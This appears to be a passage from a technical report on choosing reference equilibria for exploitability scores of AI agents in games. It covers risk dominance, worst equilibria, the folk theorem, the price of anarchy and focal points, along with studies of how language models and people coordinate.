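The Q-learning investors were less reliable when the fund could default and pay nothing to those who stayed. Average payoffs and therefore the equilibria were unchanged, but the investors redeemed too often, sometimes even where all redeeming was not an equilibrium. After early losses, they had learned to avoid staying before they had tried it enough. The risk-dominant equilibrium would have been a poor prediction of their behavior in this case, although they had matched it before.

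Communication can also change what language models do without changing which equilibrium is risk-dominant. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four models from different developers played a four-player stag hunt. None cooperated when they couldn't communicate. When each could send a single word first, the cooperation rate was 48.3%.

In groups made up of two pairs of related models, the rate was about the same with messages (50.0%) as without (52.2%), but the average payoff rose from 17.9 to 30.0 because the messages prevented mismatches that lowered payoffs. GPT-4o and o1-preview went from no cooperation to perfect coordination. These models are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. But a benchmark computed from the payoffs alone would have been the same with and without messages.

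Liu, Riemer and colleagues report in *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games* that language models in repeated games often settle on low-welfare equilibria when left alone. The researchers trained a mediator by rewarding it for the players' welfare, and it learned to intervene only in games where the models had trouble coordinating. It did better than never intervening or always intervening, but it worked poorly when the prompts differed from those it was trained on. If agents will have such a mediator in practice, their benchmark prediction should come from games played with it.

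### Why a prediction is not a fair share

Evidence that agents usually reach the risk-dominant equilibrium can support using it as a forecast. A positive score then means that the agent did worse than forecast. This can help a company budget for losses, but it doesn't show whether the agent received a reasonable share, because the forecast can reflect one side's weakness.

In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, for example, the two equilibria were tied. Suppose now that the column player gets −1 instead of 0 when each player insists on their preferred concert. The column player then loses 2 rather than 1 by deviating alone from both-Bach, so the product of the two players' deviation losses is 8 there, against 4 at both-Stravinsky. Both-Bach becomes risk-dominant, and the column player's benchmark is 1. If the row player gets the −1 instead, the product at both-Stravinsky rises to 6, against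 4 at both-Bach, and the column player's benchmark is 2.

A column agent that always gives in earns 1 against a best-responding opponent in both versions. Its exploitability score is 0 when a breakdown would hurt it and 1 when a breakdown would hurt the row player. An agent that is easier to threaten therefore looks less exploited for making the same concession. This may reflect bargaining power accurately, but an evaluator who wants to detect coercion would be building the effects of coercion into the benchmark.

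This feature goes back to the rule's origins. Nash had proposed choosing the equilibrium with the largest product of deviation losses in simple bargaining games, where talks fail if a player deviates, and Harsanyi and Selten wanted their definition to reproduce his result. In these games, the rule selects the equilibrium that maximizes the Nash welfare function, so it has some claim to fairness if the disagreement payoffs are fair. In other games, a player's deviation loss depends on the payoff they get when the players choose differently from each other, which may have nothing to do with a fair alternative.

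### More players and more options

In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the arguments from even odds, noisy payoffs and deviation losses all lead to the same equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson show that with more players they usually lead to different equilibria. For the fund-redemption game, the table gives the value of θ above which each rule selects the equilibrium in which everyone stays. The first value is from Anand and colleagues, the second follows from their formula for noisy information, and we calculated the other two.

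| Rule | What an investor assumes about the other 29 | Cutoff for θ |
|---|---|---|
| Werner Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen's resistance dominance | Each tosses a fair coin | 0.558 |
| Noisy payoffs | Every number of redemptions from 0 to 29 is equally likely | 0.572 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Each responds to a random guess about whether all the rest will redeem or all will stay | 0.579 |
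| Güth's product of deviation losses | All follow the same equilibrium | 0.604 |

At θ = 0.575, the first two rules select the equilibrium where everyone stays, which pays 1.15, and the last two select the one where everyone redeems, which pays 1. The cutoff that Anand and colleagues call risk-dominant therefore differs from the one Harsanyi and Selten's definition gives. An evaluator who reports a risk-dominant reference for a game with many players also needs to state the rule used to select it.

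When a game has more than two equilibria, risk dominance may not select one. It compares two equilibria at a time, and van Damme notes that the comparisons need not be transitive. One equilibrium can dominate a second, the second a third, and the third the first, so none dominates all the others. Harsanyi and Selten handle unresolved cases with their tracing procedure, which starts from an initial guess about how everyone will play and gradually adjusts the players' expectations until they form an equilibrium. The result may therefore depend on the initial guess.

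The way the evaluator lists the actions can also change which equilibrium is selected. In Harsanyi and Selten's full theory, players choose each action by mistake with the same small probability. If the list contains the same action twice under different names, players make that mistake twice as often, which can change the other players' best responses and therefore the selected equilibrium. For an agent that chooses from a menu of commands, two commands with identical effects could change its benchmark.

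## What if the reference is the worst equilibrium?

A risk-dominant reference depends on a forecast of which equilibrium cautious players will reach. An evaluator who distrusts such forecasts can use the worst equilibrium instead. An agent then counts as exploited only if it does worse than it would in every equilibrium of the game.

### Worst for the agent or worst for the group

"Worst" can mean the equilibrium with the lowest payoff for the agent or the one with the lowest total welfare. In the running game, the mixed equilibrium is both. Each firm gets 1.75, for a total of 3.5, compared with totals of 6 at both-Safe and 8 at both-Joint.

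The two meanings of "worst" select different equilibria in the game from Hargreaves Heap and Seven where one equilibrium gives the players 4 and 2 and another gives them 3 and 5. The first player's benchmark is 3 if "worst" means worst for that player, and 4 if it means lowest total welfare. A utilitarian evaluator looking for the best equilibrium would also choose the one that gives the first player 3, because it has the higher total.

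Exploitability measures one agent's loss, so "worst equilibrium" means worst for that agent unless we say otherwise. The benchmarks for different roles can therefore come from different equilibria. In the game just described, the benchmarks are 3 and 2, but no single equilibrium gives the two roles those payoffs.

### A loss that is hard to dispute

Using the worst equilibrium as the reference gives the lowest score of any equilibrium, so a positive score shows a loss whichever equilibrium a critic prefers. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, finds a similar advantage in worst-case bounds on how inefficient selfish behaviour can be. Such a bound covers every equilibrium, so nobody has to predict which one the players will reach.

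Even when the reference is the worst equilibrium, a positive score can consist entirely of the premium, which is the part of the benchmark that the agent couldn't have guaranteed itself. In the game with payoffs of 3 and 4, the first player has a security value of 2, so its premium relative to the worst equilibrium is 1. In the running game, that premium is 0.

A positive score also doesn't show that someone took advantage of the agent. Roughgarden warns that players may never reach an equilibrium, for instance because they fail to coordinate on one of several. When that happens in the running game, both firms get lower payoffs than in the worst equilibrium.

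The main drawback of this reference is that it does not count missed cooperation. An agent that always plays Safe in the running game scores −1.25 against a best-responding opponent, although both firms could have had 4. Repeating the game makes this problem worse because it adds many cooperative equilibria without removing the bad ones.

### The folk theorem

The folk theorem describes which average payoffs the equilibria of a repeated game can give. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state a version for infinitely repeated games in which players value later rounds slightly less than earlier ones.

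In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can get at least 1 per round by always defecting, so no equilibrium can give it less. In other two-player games, the lower limit on a player's equilibrium payoff is likewise its security value in a single round, provided players can randomise.

We next consider the payoffs that the players could get if they agreed on a pattern of play. Every pattern yields a weighted average of the payoffs from the four outcomes of a single round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these payoffs are (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1).

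The last step is to show that the players can enforce any such average that gives each of them more than its lower limit. They follow a pattern that produces the average, and if one of them departs from it, the other permanently switches to the strategy that holds the deviator to its limit. The deviator gains for one round and loses on average from then on. If the players are patient enough, the loss outweighs the gain, so both keep to the pattern and the strategies form an equilibrium.

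The pattern can be quite unfair. Suppose that in odd rounds the agent defects while its partner cooperates, and that in even rounds both cooperate. The agent averages 4 and the partner 1.5. The partner is most tempted to defect in an even round, when defecting would give it 5 instead of 3. But it would then get 1 in every later round instead of alternating between 0 and 3. Let δ again be the weight on the next round relative to the current one. Expressed per round, keeping to the pattern is worth 3/(1 + δ) to the partner, and defecting is worth 5 − 4δ. The partner does at least as well by keeping to the pattern if δ is at least about 0.843. A lower δ is enough to deter the other deviations.

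Fudenberg and Maskin assume that the players see a shared random signal, which lets them mix outcomes in any proportion. Their later note, *The Dispensability of Public Randomization*, shows that sufficiently patient players can get exactly the same payoffs without it.

Excluding equilibria that rest on empty threats doesn't shorten the list in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A threat can be empty because punishing a deviator hurts the punisher too, who may then prefer not to carry it out. But the punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, which is an equilibrium of the single round, so neither player gains by abandoning it once it has begun. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that in every two-player game, patient players can sustain the same range of payoffs even if all threats must be credible.

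A known last round may not determine the benchmark either. Players who are certain of each other's payoffs defect in every round of a match with a fixed length. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that if there is a small chance that a player has unusual payoffs, a long enough match has equilibria with payoffs close to any that the folk theorem allows. Which equilibria it has depends on those unusual payoffs.

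### From 1 to 13/3

If the players are patient, the agent's average equilibrium payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can range from 1 to 13/3 per round. Mutual defection gives it 1. It can get at most 13/3 because three times its payoff plus twice its partner's can't exceed 15, and the partner can guarantee itself at least 1 by always defecting.

| Outcome of a round | Agent | Partner | 3 × agent + 2 × partner |
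|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Only the agent defects | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Only the partner defects | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The sum never exceeds 15 in any round, so it can't exceed 15 on average. The partner must average at least 1, which leaves at most 13 for three times the agent's payoff. The agent therefore averages at most 13/3, or about 4.33.

A three-round cycle reaches this limit. Both players cooperate once, and then the agent defects twice while the partner cooperates. The agent gets 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 and the partner gets 3, so the partner averages exactly 1 per round, the same as under permanent mutual defection. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for players who discount the future covers payoffs arbitrarily close to this limit, and they note that the end points are also included if players care only about their long-run averages.

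If an evaluator used the equilibrium that pays 13/3 as the reference, even permanent mutual cooperation would count as a loss of 4/3. Two tit-for-tat players would each get an exploitability score of 4/3, although neither took advantage of the other. They couldn't both earn 13/3, because that would require a total of 26/3 per round, and no outcome has a total above 6.

An agent could score close to zero by this standard, but only by taking almost everything for itself. It would follow the three-round cycle with a few extra rounds of mutual cooperation, and defect forever if its partner ever refused. A patient best-responding partner would accept, since accepting would give it slightly more than 1. Relative to the worst equilibrium, the same agent would score about −10/3.

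The choice of reference can thus change a score in this game by up to 10/3. This exceeds the gap between the floor payoffs of any two of the strategies introduced earlier (always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat), whichever opponent they face. When patient players repeat the running game, a firm's equilibrium payoff can also take any value from 1.75 to 4, instead of only 1.75, 3 or 4.

Fudenberg and Maskin cite a result by Dilip Abreu that if credible threats can sustain an outcome, the threat of switching to the equilibrium that is worst for whoever deviates is enough to sustain it. An agent that scores zero relative to the worst equilibrium is therefore doing as well as a player being punished for deviating.

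### How three strategies score

The table compares a reference of 3, the payoff of mutual cooperation, with a reference of 1, the payoff of the worst equilibrium. All figures are long-run averages per round.

| Opponent | Agent | Floor payoff | Score if reference is 3 | Score if reference is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Always cooperate | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Hostile | Tit-for-tat | 1 | 2 | 0 |
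| Hostile | Always defect | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Patient best-responding | Always cooperate | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Patient best-responding | Tit-for-tat | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Patient best-responding | Always defect | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The "always cooperate" strategy scores at least 1 in every row. It is the clearest case for using the worst equilibrium as the reference, because an agent that gets 0 when it could have guaranteed 1 has been exploited no matter which equilibrium we compare it to.

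Always defect scores 0 against both opponents when the reference is 1, so it looks perfectly robust. No opponent can push it below the reference, but none has a reason to cooperate with it. When the reference is 3, it scores 2 because it missed out on cooperation.

A hostile opponent defects against both tit-for-tat and always-defect, so the two play differently only in the first round, which hardly matters in a long match. Their scores differ much only against the best-responding opponent, which cooperates with tit-for-tat to get cooperation in return.

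Changing the reference from 3 to 1 preserves this difference but moves it below zero. An evaluator who reports only whether an agent is exploited, or who replaces negative scores with zero, would then conclude that neither tit-for-tat nor always defect is exploited. With a reference of 3, either evaluator would find that the best-responding opponent exploits always defect but not tit-for-tat.

### Equilibria that pay only the security value

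The worst equilibrium in the running game is the mixed one, which gives the agent its security value of 1.75. The agent could therefore reach this benchmark against any opponent, but not by playing its equilibrium strategy, which guarantees only −0.125.

Game theorists have long doubted that anyone should play such a strategy. According to Hargreaves Heap and Seven, Harsanyi (1966), in *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, called a game "unprofitable" if its equilibrium gives the players no more than they could guarantee themselves, and argued that the rational choice is the strategy that secures that guarantee. Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, also leaned toward that strategy. Aumann later wrote of these games that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

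Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, works through an example from Aumann and Maschler.

| | Other plays Left | Other plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Top** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent plays Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the agent plays Top half the time and the other player plays Left a third of the time. The agent averages 2/3 and the other player 1/2. But if the agent plays Top only a third of the time, it averages 2/3 whatever the other player does. It loses nothing if the other player follows the equilibrium, because every strategy then earns the agent 2/3. The equilibrium strategy earns only 1/2 if the other player chooses Right. Sorin concludes that no strong argument supports the equilibrium strategy when the game is played once.

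The safe strategies also have a weakness, because they don't form an equilibrium. The other player, if it expects the agent to play Top a third of the time, can raise its own average from 1/2 to 2/3 by always playing Left. An agent that foresees this should always play Top and collect 2, which gives the other player a reason to switch to Right. Only the equilibrium strategies give neither player a reason to switch.

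Experiments support the doubts about equilibrium play more than they support the proposed alternative of playing safe. In *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, Morgan and Sefton (2002) had people play two such games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Neither the equilibrium strategy nor the safe one made up more than 53% of choices in either game.

Exploitability against a hostile opponent favors the safe strategy. In Aumann and Maschler's game, the safe strategy scores 0 and the equilibrium strategy scores 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. That game has only one equilibrium, so there is no reference to choose. But the running example has two other equilibria, and a firm that settles for a guaranteed 1.75 gives up the chance of 3 or 4.

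Playing safe can even give players more than they would get in the game's only equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a symmetric game with three actions in which each player gets 5.75 in equilibrium. The safe strategy guarantees only 5.5, but two players who both use it get 6.125 each. An agent can therefore do better in a particular match than in any equilibrium, even if it neither tries to cooperate nor plays a best response.

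The mixed equilibrium of the running game is also mutual punishment, since each firm plays Joint with probability 5/8, the probability that holds the other to its security value. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that if both players in a two-player game minimize the other's best possible payoff, neither gets more than it would in its worst equilibrium. In the running game, the worst equilibrium gives the firms no more than this mutual punishment does.

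Some evaluators may want to exclude the mixed equilibrium because it is fragile. If one firm's expectations of the other change even slightly, that firm has a reason to stop randomising. Without the mixed equilibrium, the worst equilibrium is both-Safe and the benchmark rises from 1.75 to 3. A report that uses the worst equilibrium needs to state whether mixed equilibria count.

### Price of anarchy and price of stability

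Computer scientists use the worst equilibrium in the other sense, the one with the lowest total welfare, to measure how much a system loses when nobody coordinates its users. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), a journal version of a 1999 paper, defines the price of anarchy as the ratio between the cost of the worst equilibrium and the lowest cost a central planner could achieve. Earlier work had compared the planner's optimum with the best equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou chose the worst because they wanted to know how much harm a lack of coordination could do.

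Their simplest example has two users who each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. A planner would give each user its own link, so the busier link would carry 1 unit. But picking links at random is also an equilibrium, and it is a mixed one, like the bad equilibrium in the running game. Half the time both users pick the same link, which then carries 2 units. The busier link therefore carries 1.5 units on average, and the price of anarchy is 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou prove that with two identical links the ratio never exceeds 3/2, however many users there are and however much traffic each sends.

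The price of stability compares the best equilibrium with the same optimum. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues argue that this is the right comparison when a protocol proposes a solution that each user can accept or reject, because the protocol's designer will propose the best solution that nobody wants to leave.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose ten users need to connect the same two points and can share a link that costs 1 or a link that costs 10, splitting the cost equally. If all ten use the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who switched alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so nobody gains by switching. This equilibrium costs ten times as much as the best one, in which everyone uses the cheap link and pays 0.1. The price of anarchy is therefore 10, and the price of stability is 1.

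Even the best equilibrium can cost more than the optimum. In another example from Anshelevich and colleagues, ten users can share a link that costs slightly more than 1, or each can use a private link. The first user's private link costs 1, the second's 1/2, the third's 1/3 and so on. If all ten share, each pays slightly more than 1/10, so the tenth user leaves for a private link that costs 1/10. The remaining nine then pay slightly more than 1/9 each, so the ninth leaves, and this continues until nobody shares. The total cost rises to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that in ten-user games of this type, the best equilibrium never costs more than about 2.93 times the optimum.

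The same comparisons for the games used earlier are as follows, with payoffs in place of costs.

| Game | Total in worst equilibrium | Total in best equilibrium | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running game, one round | 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one round | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated by patient players (per round) | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Repetition makes the best equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma fully efficient and leaves the worst one at a third of the optimum.

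These measures describe a game, so they can't replace an agent's exploitability score. They also don't show how the players divide the total. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has an equilibrium where the agent's payoff is 1 and its partner's is 13/3. The total is 16/3, or 89% of the highest possible, yet no equilibrium is worse for the agent.

They are also ratios, so like the normalised scores discussed earlier, they depend on where zero is on the payoff scale. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the running game lowers the worst equilibrium's share of the optimal total from 44% to 25%. Delays and construction costs have a natural zero, so the problem is less serious for networks.

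Research on the price of anarchy does offer a way to bound the worst case without finding the worst equilibrium, which can be as hard as finding the best. Roughgarden's method compares any outcome s with the optimum s*. Let C be the total cost to all players. For each player, work out what it would pay if it alone switched from s to its part in s*, and add up these amounts. Suppose that for every s the sum is at most

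λC(s*) + μC(s)

where λ is positive and μ is less than 1. If s is an equilibrium, no player gains by switching, so C(s) is no larger than the sum. Hence C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), and rearranging shows that C(s) is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. In traffic networks where the delay on each link rises in a straight line with the number of users, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 satisfy the condition, so no equilibrium costs more than 5/2 times the optimum.

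Because the condition covers every outcome, the bound also applies to players who never settle into an equilibrium. Roughgarden proves that it holds for the average cost over time if no player could have done noticeably better by repeating one fixed action throughout. This partly answers the objection that worst-equilibrium results are useful only if players reach an equilibrium, but the bound is on the group's total cost and doesn't limit any one player's loss.

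## What if the reference is the equilibrium that players expect of each other?

An evaluator can identify the highest-welfare, risk-dominant or worst equilibrium from the payoffs alone. But people often settle on an equilibrium for reasons that the payoffs leave out. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, though keeping right would work equally well if everyone did it. An evaluator can use the equilibrium that players expect of each other as the reference, so that an agent counts as exploited if it gets less than it would in that equilibrium.

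### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon, according to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling’s focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017). Any other place and time would also have been an equilibrium. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling used the term "focal point" for a solution that stands out in this way.

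Payoffs alone can't identify a focal point. Suppose two players each name one of ten towns and both get a payoff of 1 if they match. Swapping the names of two towns leaves the payoff table unchanged, so a rule that uses only payoffs can't single out London. The choice of focal town doesn't affect an exploitability score here because every match gives the same payoffs, but the choice of equilibrium does affect the score when the equilibria divide the payoffs differently.

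*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a game of this kind called the Bargaining Table. Two players, Blue and Yellow, each have a square on a nine-by-nine board, with discs of different values scattered around them. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to one of the two. If they agree about a disc, the player it was assigned to gets its value. If they disagree, each loses 20% of the disc's value.

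On one board, the discs are worth 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. All 32 ways of dividing them are equilibria, since a player who disputes a disc only turns a gain or a zero into a loss. Every division totals 12, so the utilitarian welfare function ranks them all equally. Six of them give each player 6, and the egalitarian function ranks those six equally. But giving each disc to the nearer player singles out one division, which also happens to give each player 6.

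If we move one of Blue's 3-point discs three columns towards Yellow, the game stays the same, because the payoffs don't depend on where the discs lie. But the nearness rule now gives Blue 3 and Yellow 9. A Blue agent that claims only Blue's other disc and leaves the rest to Yellow gets 3 against a best-responding opponent on both boards. With the nearness rule as the reference, its exploitability is 3 on the first board and 0 on the second.

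Nearness may have less influence when people can negotiate. The American Economic Association describes a 2014 experiment by Andrea Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui in which pairs had 90 seconds to divide discs on a similar board. On one unbalanced layout, the favoured player averaged 10% more than the other over 72 matches. Many pairs ignored the layout and fought over the most valuable disc until one player backed down just before time ran out.

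### How people settle on the same answer

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put the same open questions to two groups. The 88 people in one group gave any answer they liked, while the 90 in the other tried to match an unknown partner. Asked to name a year, many people in the first group gave the year of their birth, and only 8% of the group gave the most common answer. In the second group, 61% wrote 1990, which was the current year. Asked for a boy's name, 9% of the first group and 50% of the second answered John.

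A coordination index measures how well a group does this. It is the probability that two people drawn at random from the group gave the same answer. If m_j of n people gave answer j, the index is

Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / n(n − 1)

where the sum runs over all the answers. Since 55 of the 90 people wrote 1990, the index for that question is at least (55 × 54)/(90 × 89), or 0.37. When people choose from a fixed list, researchers often multiply the index by the number of options. Random choice then gives about 1, and complete agreement on a list of five gives 5.

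There are two main explanations of how people manage this. One is level-k reasoning, which starts with a level-0 player who picks whatever appeals to them without thinking about their partner. A level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 partner, a level-2 player best-responds to a level-1 partner, and so on. In a matching game, a level-1 player gives the answer that a level-0 partner would most likely pick, and players at higher levels give the same answer. People should therefore coordinate on the answer they think others would pick without considering a partner.

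In team reasoning, a player instead looks for the rule that would work best if both players followed it, then follows it. "Choose the odd one out" is a good rule when only one option stands out, even if few people would pick that option for its own sake. One list that Aharon and colleagues use is Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. A level-k reasoner would pick Florida if they expected others to like it best, while a team reasoner would pick Ontario, the only one outside the United States.

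*Explaining focal points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested the two explanations with 14 lists in Amsterdam and another 14 in Nottingham. Some participants were asked to pick an option, some to guess what a partner had picked and some to coordinate. Aharon and colleagues report the study's normalised indices as follows.

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
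| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

In Amsterdam, people trying to coordinate agreed much more than people guessing, and Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning. In Nottingham, most people trying to coordinate chose Florida from the list above, and the results fitted a version of level-k reasoning better. The researchers concluded that how people reason depends on the context. An evaluator therefore can't work out the focal equilibrium from either theory alone and has to ask the people concerned.

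More equal payoffs also seem to help. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied games with three equilibria, two of which the players couldn't tell apart. Players who aim for one of those two will match only half the time, so the third can be the best choice for the two players together even if it pays less. Players were more likely to reason this way when the third equilibrium divided the payoffs more equally than the others.

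When the same problem keeps coming up, people can rely on precedent. The philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) defines a convention as a regularity that people in a recurring situation follow, expect each other to follow, and prefer to follow as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked if everyone had followed it, and all of this must be common knowledge.

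Lewis also required that each person want the others to conform. In the running game, both-Safe meets this condition, because a firm that plays Safe is better off if the other firm does too. Mutual defection in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma does not, because a defector would rather the other player cooperated. Even if people correctly expect each other to defect, they are not following a convention in Lewis's sense.

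### When players prefer different equilibria

In all the list games above, the players don't care which answer they agree on. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), by Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich, describes what happens when they do. In one experiment, two students each chose X or Y and earned money only if they matched. In one version, a match paid each student $5. In another, matching on X paid Player 1 $5 and Player 2 $6, and matching on Y paid the reverse. Other versions made the difference between the two players' payments smaller or larger.

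| Payoffs for a match | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

(In the unequal versions, Player 2 gets the larger amount at both-X and Player 1 gets it at both-Y.)

Even a ten-cent difference pushed the matching rate below the 50% that two coin tosses would have produced. When ten cents were at stake, most players chose the option better for their partner, but with a dollar or more at stake, most chose the option better for themselves. Both tendencies led partners to choose different options.

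Level-k reasoning can explain this reversal. Suppose a level-0 player chooses the option that pays them more with probability p, which is slightly above a half. A level-1 Player 1 then expects Player 2 to choose X with probability p. In the ten-cent version, X earns Player 1 an average of 5p and Y earns 5.10(1 − p), so X is better if p is above 0.505. In the one-dollar version, X is better only if p is above 6/11, or 0.545. If p is 0.52, Player 1 chooses Player 2's preferred option, X, in the ten-cent version and their own, Y, in the one-dollar version. Player 2 reasons the same way, so two level-1 players never choose the same option.

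These choices were also costly. Based on the percentages in the table, Player 1 averaged about $2.57 in the one-dollar version, but could have guaranteed an average of $2.73 against any partner by choosing X with probability 6/11.

This is a serious problem for the focal reference because the choice of equilibrium matters most when the equilibria give the agent different payoffs, and in those games people tend not to share expectations. If an evaluator used both-X as the reference in the one-dollar version because X is focal when payoffs are equal, the benchmark would be an outcome that only 20% of pairs reached. A report that uses a focal reference should therefore include the coordination rate. With two options, a rate near 50% means the players don't jointly expect any one equilibrium.

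### What language models find salient

Language models learn from human writing, so they might share people's focal points. Aharon and colleagues tested this on more than 20 models. They describe what stands out to a player with a salience function S, which assigns each equilibrium e a nonnegative number S(e). The player's focal equilibrium is the one with the highest number. Two players with different salience functions may fail to match even if each has an obvious choice. Because the function is unknown, researchers have to infer it from players' choices.

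The models answered the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions 90 times each, with the options in three random orders. The main comparison pooled the answers of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When asked just to pick an option, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When asked to guess or coordinate, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models agreed more within a family than across families.

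Some of the differences came from everyday knowledge. When people had to coordinate on a time of the week, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models' answers split between two options. When offered a choice of prizes, people coordinated on money, but the models most often chose chocolate.

Aharon and colleagues ran two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Higher effort didn't improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, although the order was random. When told to think about local culture, it sometimes chose 1978 from a list of years because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year. People trying to match each other mostly chose 2000.

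Asking for culturally relevant answers nonetheless raised the models' coordination to or above the human level in both cities. On the time-of-week question, their index rose to 4.74 out of 5. But the cultural prompt also changed the partner's description, from another language model in the standard prompt to a person from the same city, which may account for part of the improvement.

A high index also doesn't mean that models and people have the same focal point. When a different prompt recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario from the list of states. Their index was 2.86, close to the 2.88 that people reached by favouring Florida, yet a model and a person would rarely have matched. Aharon and colleagues measured this problem directly by mixing human answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. In the coordination task, the mixed group's index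 was lower than the human-only index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The cultural prompt reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49.

Models can also disagree about what is natural. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) showed one model a cat or a dog, and it could signal which to a second model by switching a light on or off. Both players got 10 if the second model guessed correctly and lost 10 if it guessed wrong. The first model could also give up 5 to let the second see the animal, for a safe total of 5. Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat, but GPT-5.2 took a light to mean a dog, and each described its own reading as the usual or natural one. Calling the signals "red" and "blue", or translating the description into German, changed how often models chose the safe option, although the payoffs were the same.

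Hayler and colleagues also found that more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the safe option more often, but made Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini more likely to imagine a shared convention that didn't exist.

In the Bargaining Table, GPT-oss played much like a player following the nearness rule. Aharon and colleagues compared its results with existing data from 93 university students. The table gives total payoffs over ten boards, with a person as the second player in every row.

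| First player | First player's total | Second player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 |
| Gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 |

The nearness rule did better with people than people did with each other, which is good evidence that nearness is focal when players can't talk. But people who relied on it were highly exploitable. They ended up 45 points worse off with a player who claimed everything than with a player who followed the rule, while the greedy player gained less than 6 points by abandoning the rule.

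With no special instructions, replacing the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-oss with the 120-billion-parameter one raised the human partner's average total from 18.8 to 32.0, while the model's own average stayed at 28.5. An exploitability score for the model would barely change, because it counts only the model's own payoff.

### One agent in two populations

Expectations also differ between groups of people. In *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games* (2014), Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing studied over 1,000 online participants, mostly in India and the United States. Their game had two equilibria with very unequal payoffs and one with equal payoffs but a slightly lower total. Participants in India played for the unequal equilibria significantly more often than those in the United States. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Jackson said that players in the two countries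 also expected different things of the other player.

The asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game from earlier shows how this affects a score. Both-Bach gives the row player 4 and the column player 1, and both-Stravinsky gives each player 2. Suppose people in one city expect both-Bach, people in another expect both-Stravinsky, and we test two column agents in each city.

| | Column always plays Bach | Column always plays Stravinsky |
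|---|---|---|
| Floor payoff, best-responding opponent | 1 | 2 |
| Score in the Bach city (reference 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Score in the Stravinsky city (reference 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff when the row player follows custom, Bach city | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff when the row player follows custom, Stravinsky city | 0 | 2 |

The agent that always plays Bach is robust in the Bach city and exploited in the Stravinsky city. In the Stravinsky city, a row player who notices the agent's habit can switch to Bach and get 4 instead of the customary 2, leaving the agent with 1 instead of 2. In the Bach city, everyone already expects these choices and payoffs.

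The agent that always plays Stravinsky has the better score in both cities. But the last two rows of the table show that it earns nothing against row players who follow custom in the Bach city. These players are neither hostile nor best-responding, and an evaluator who expects the agent to meet them should report its payoff against them separately.

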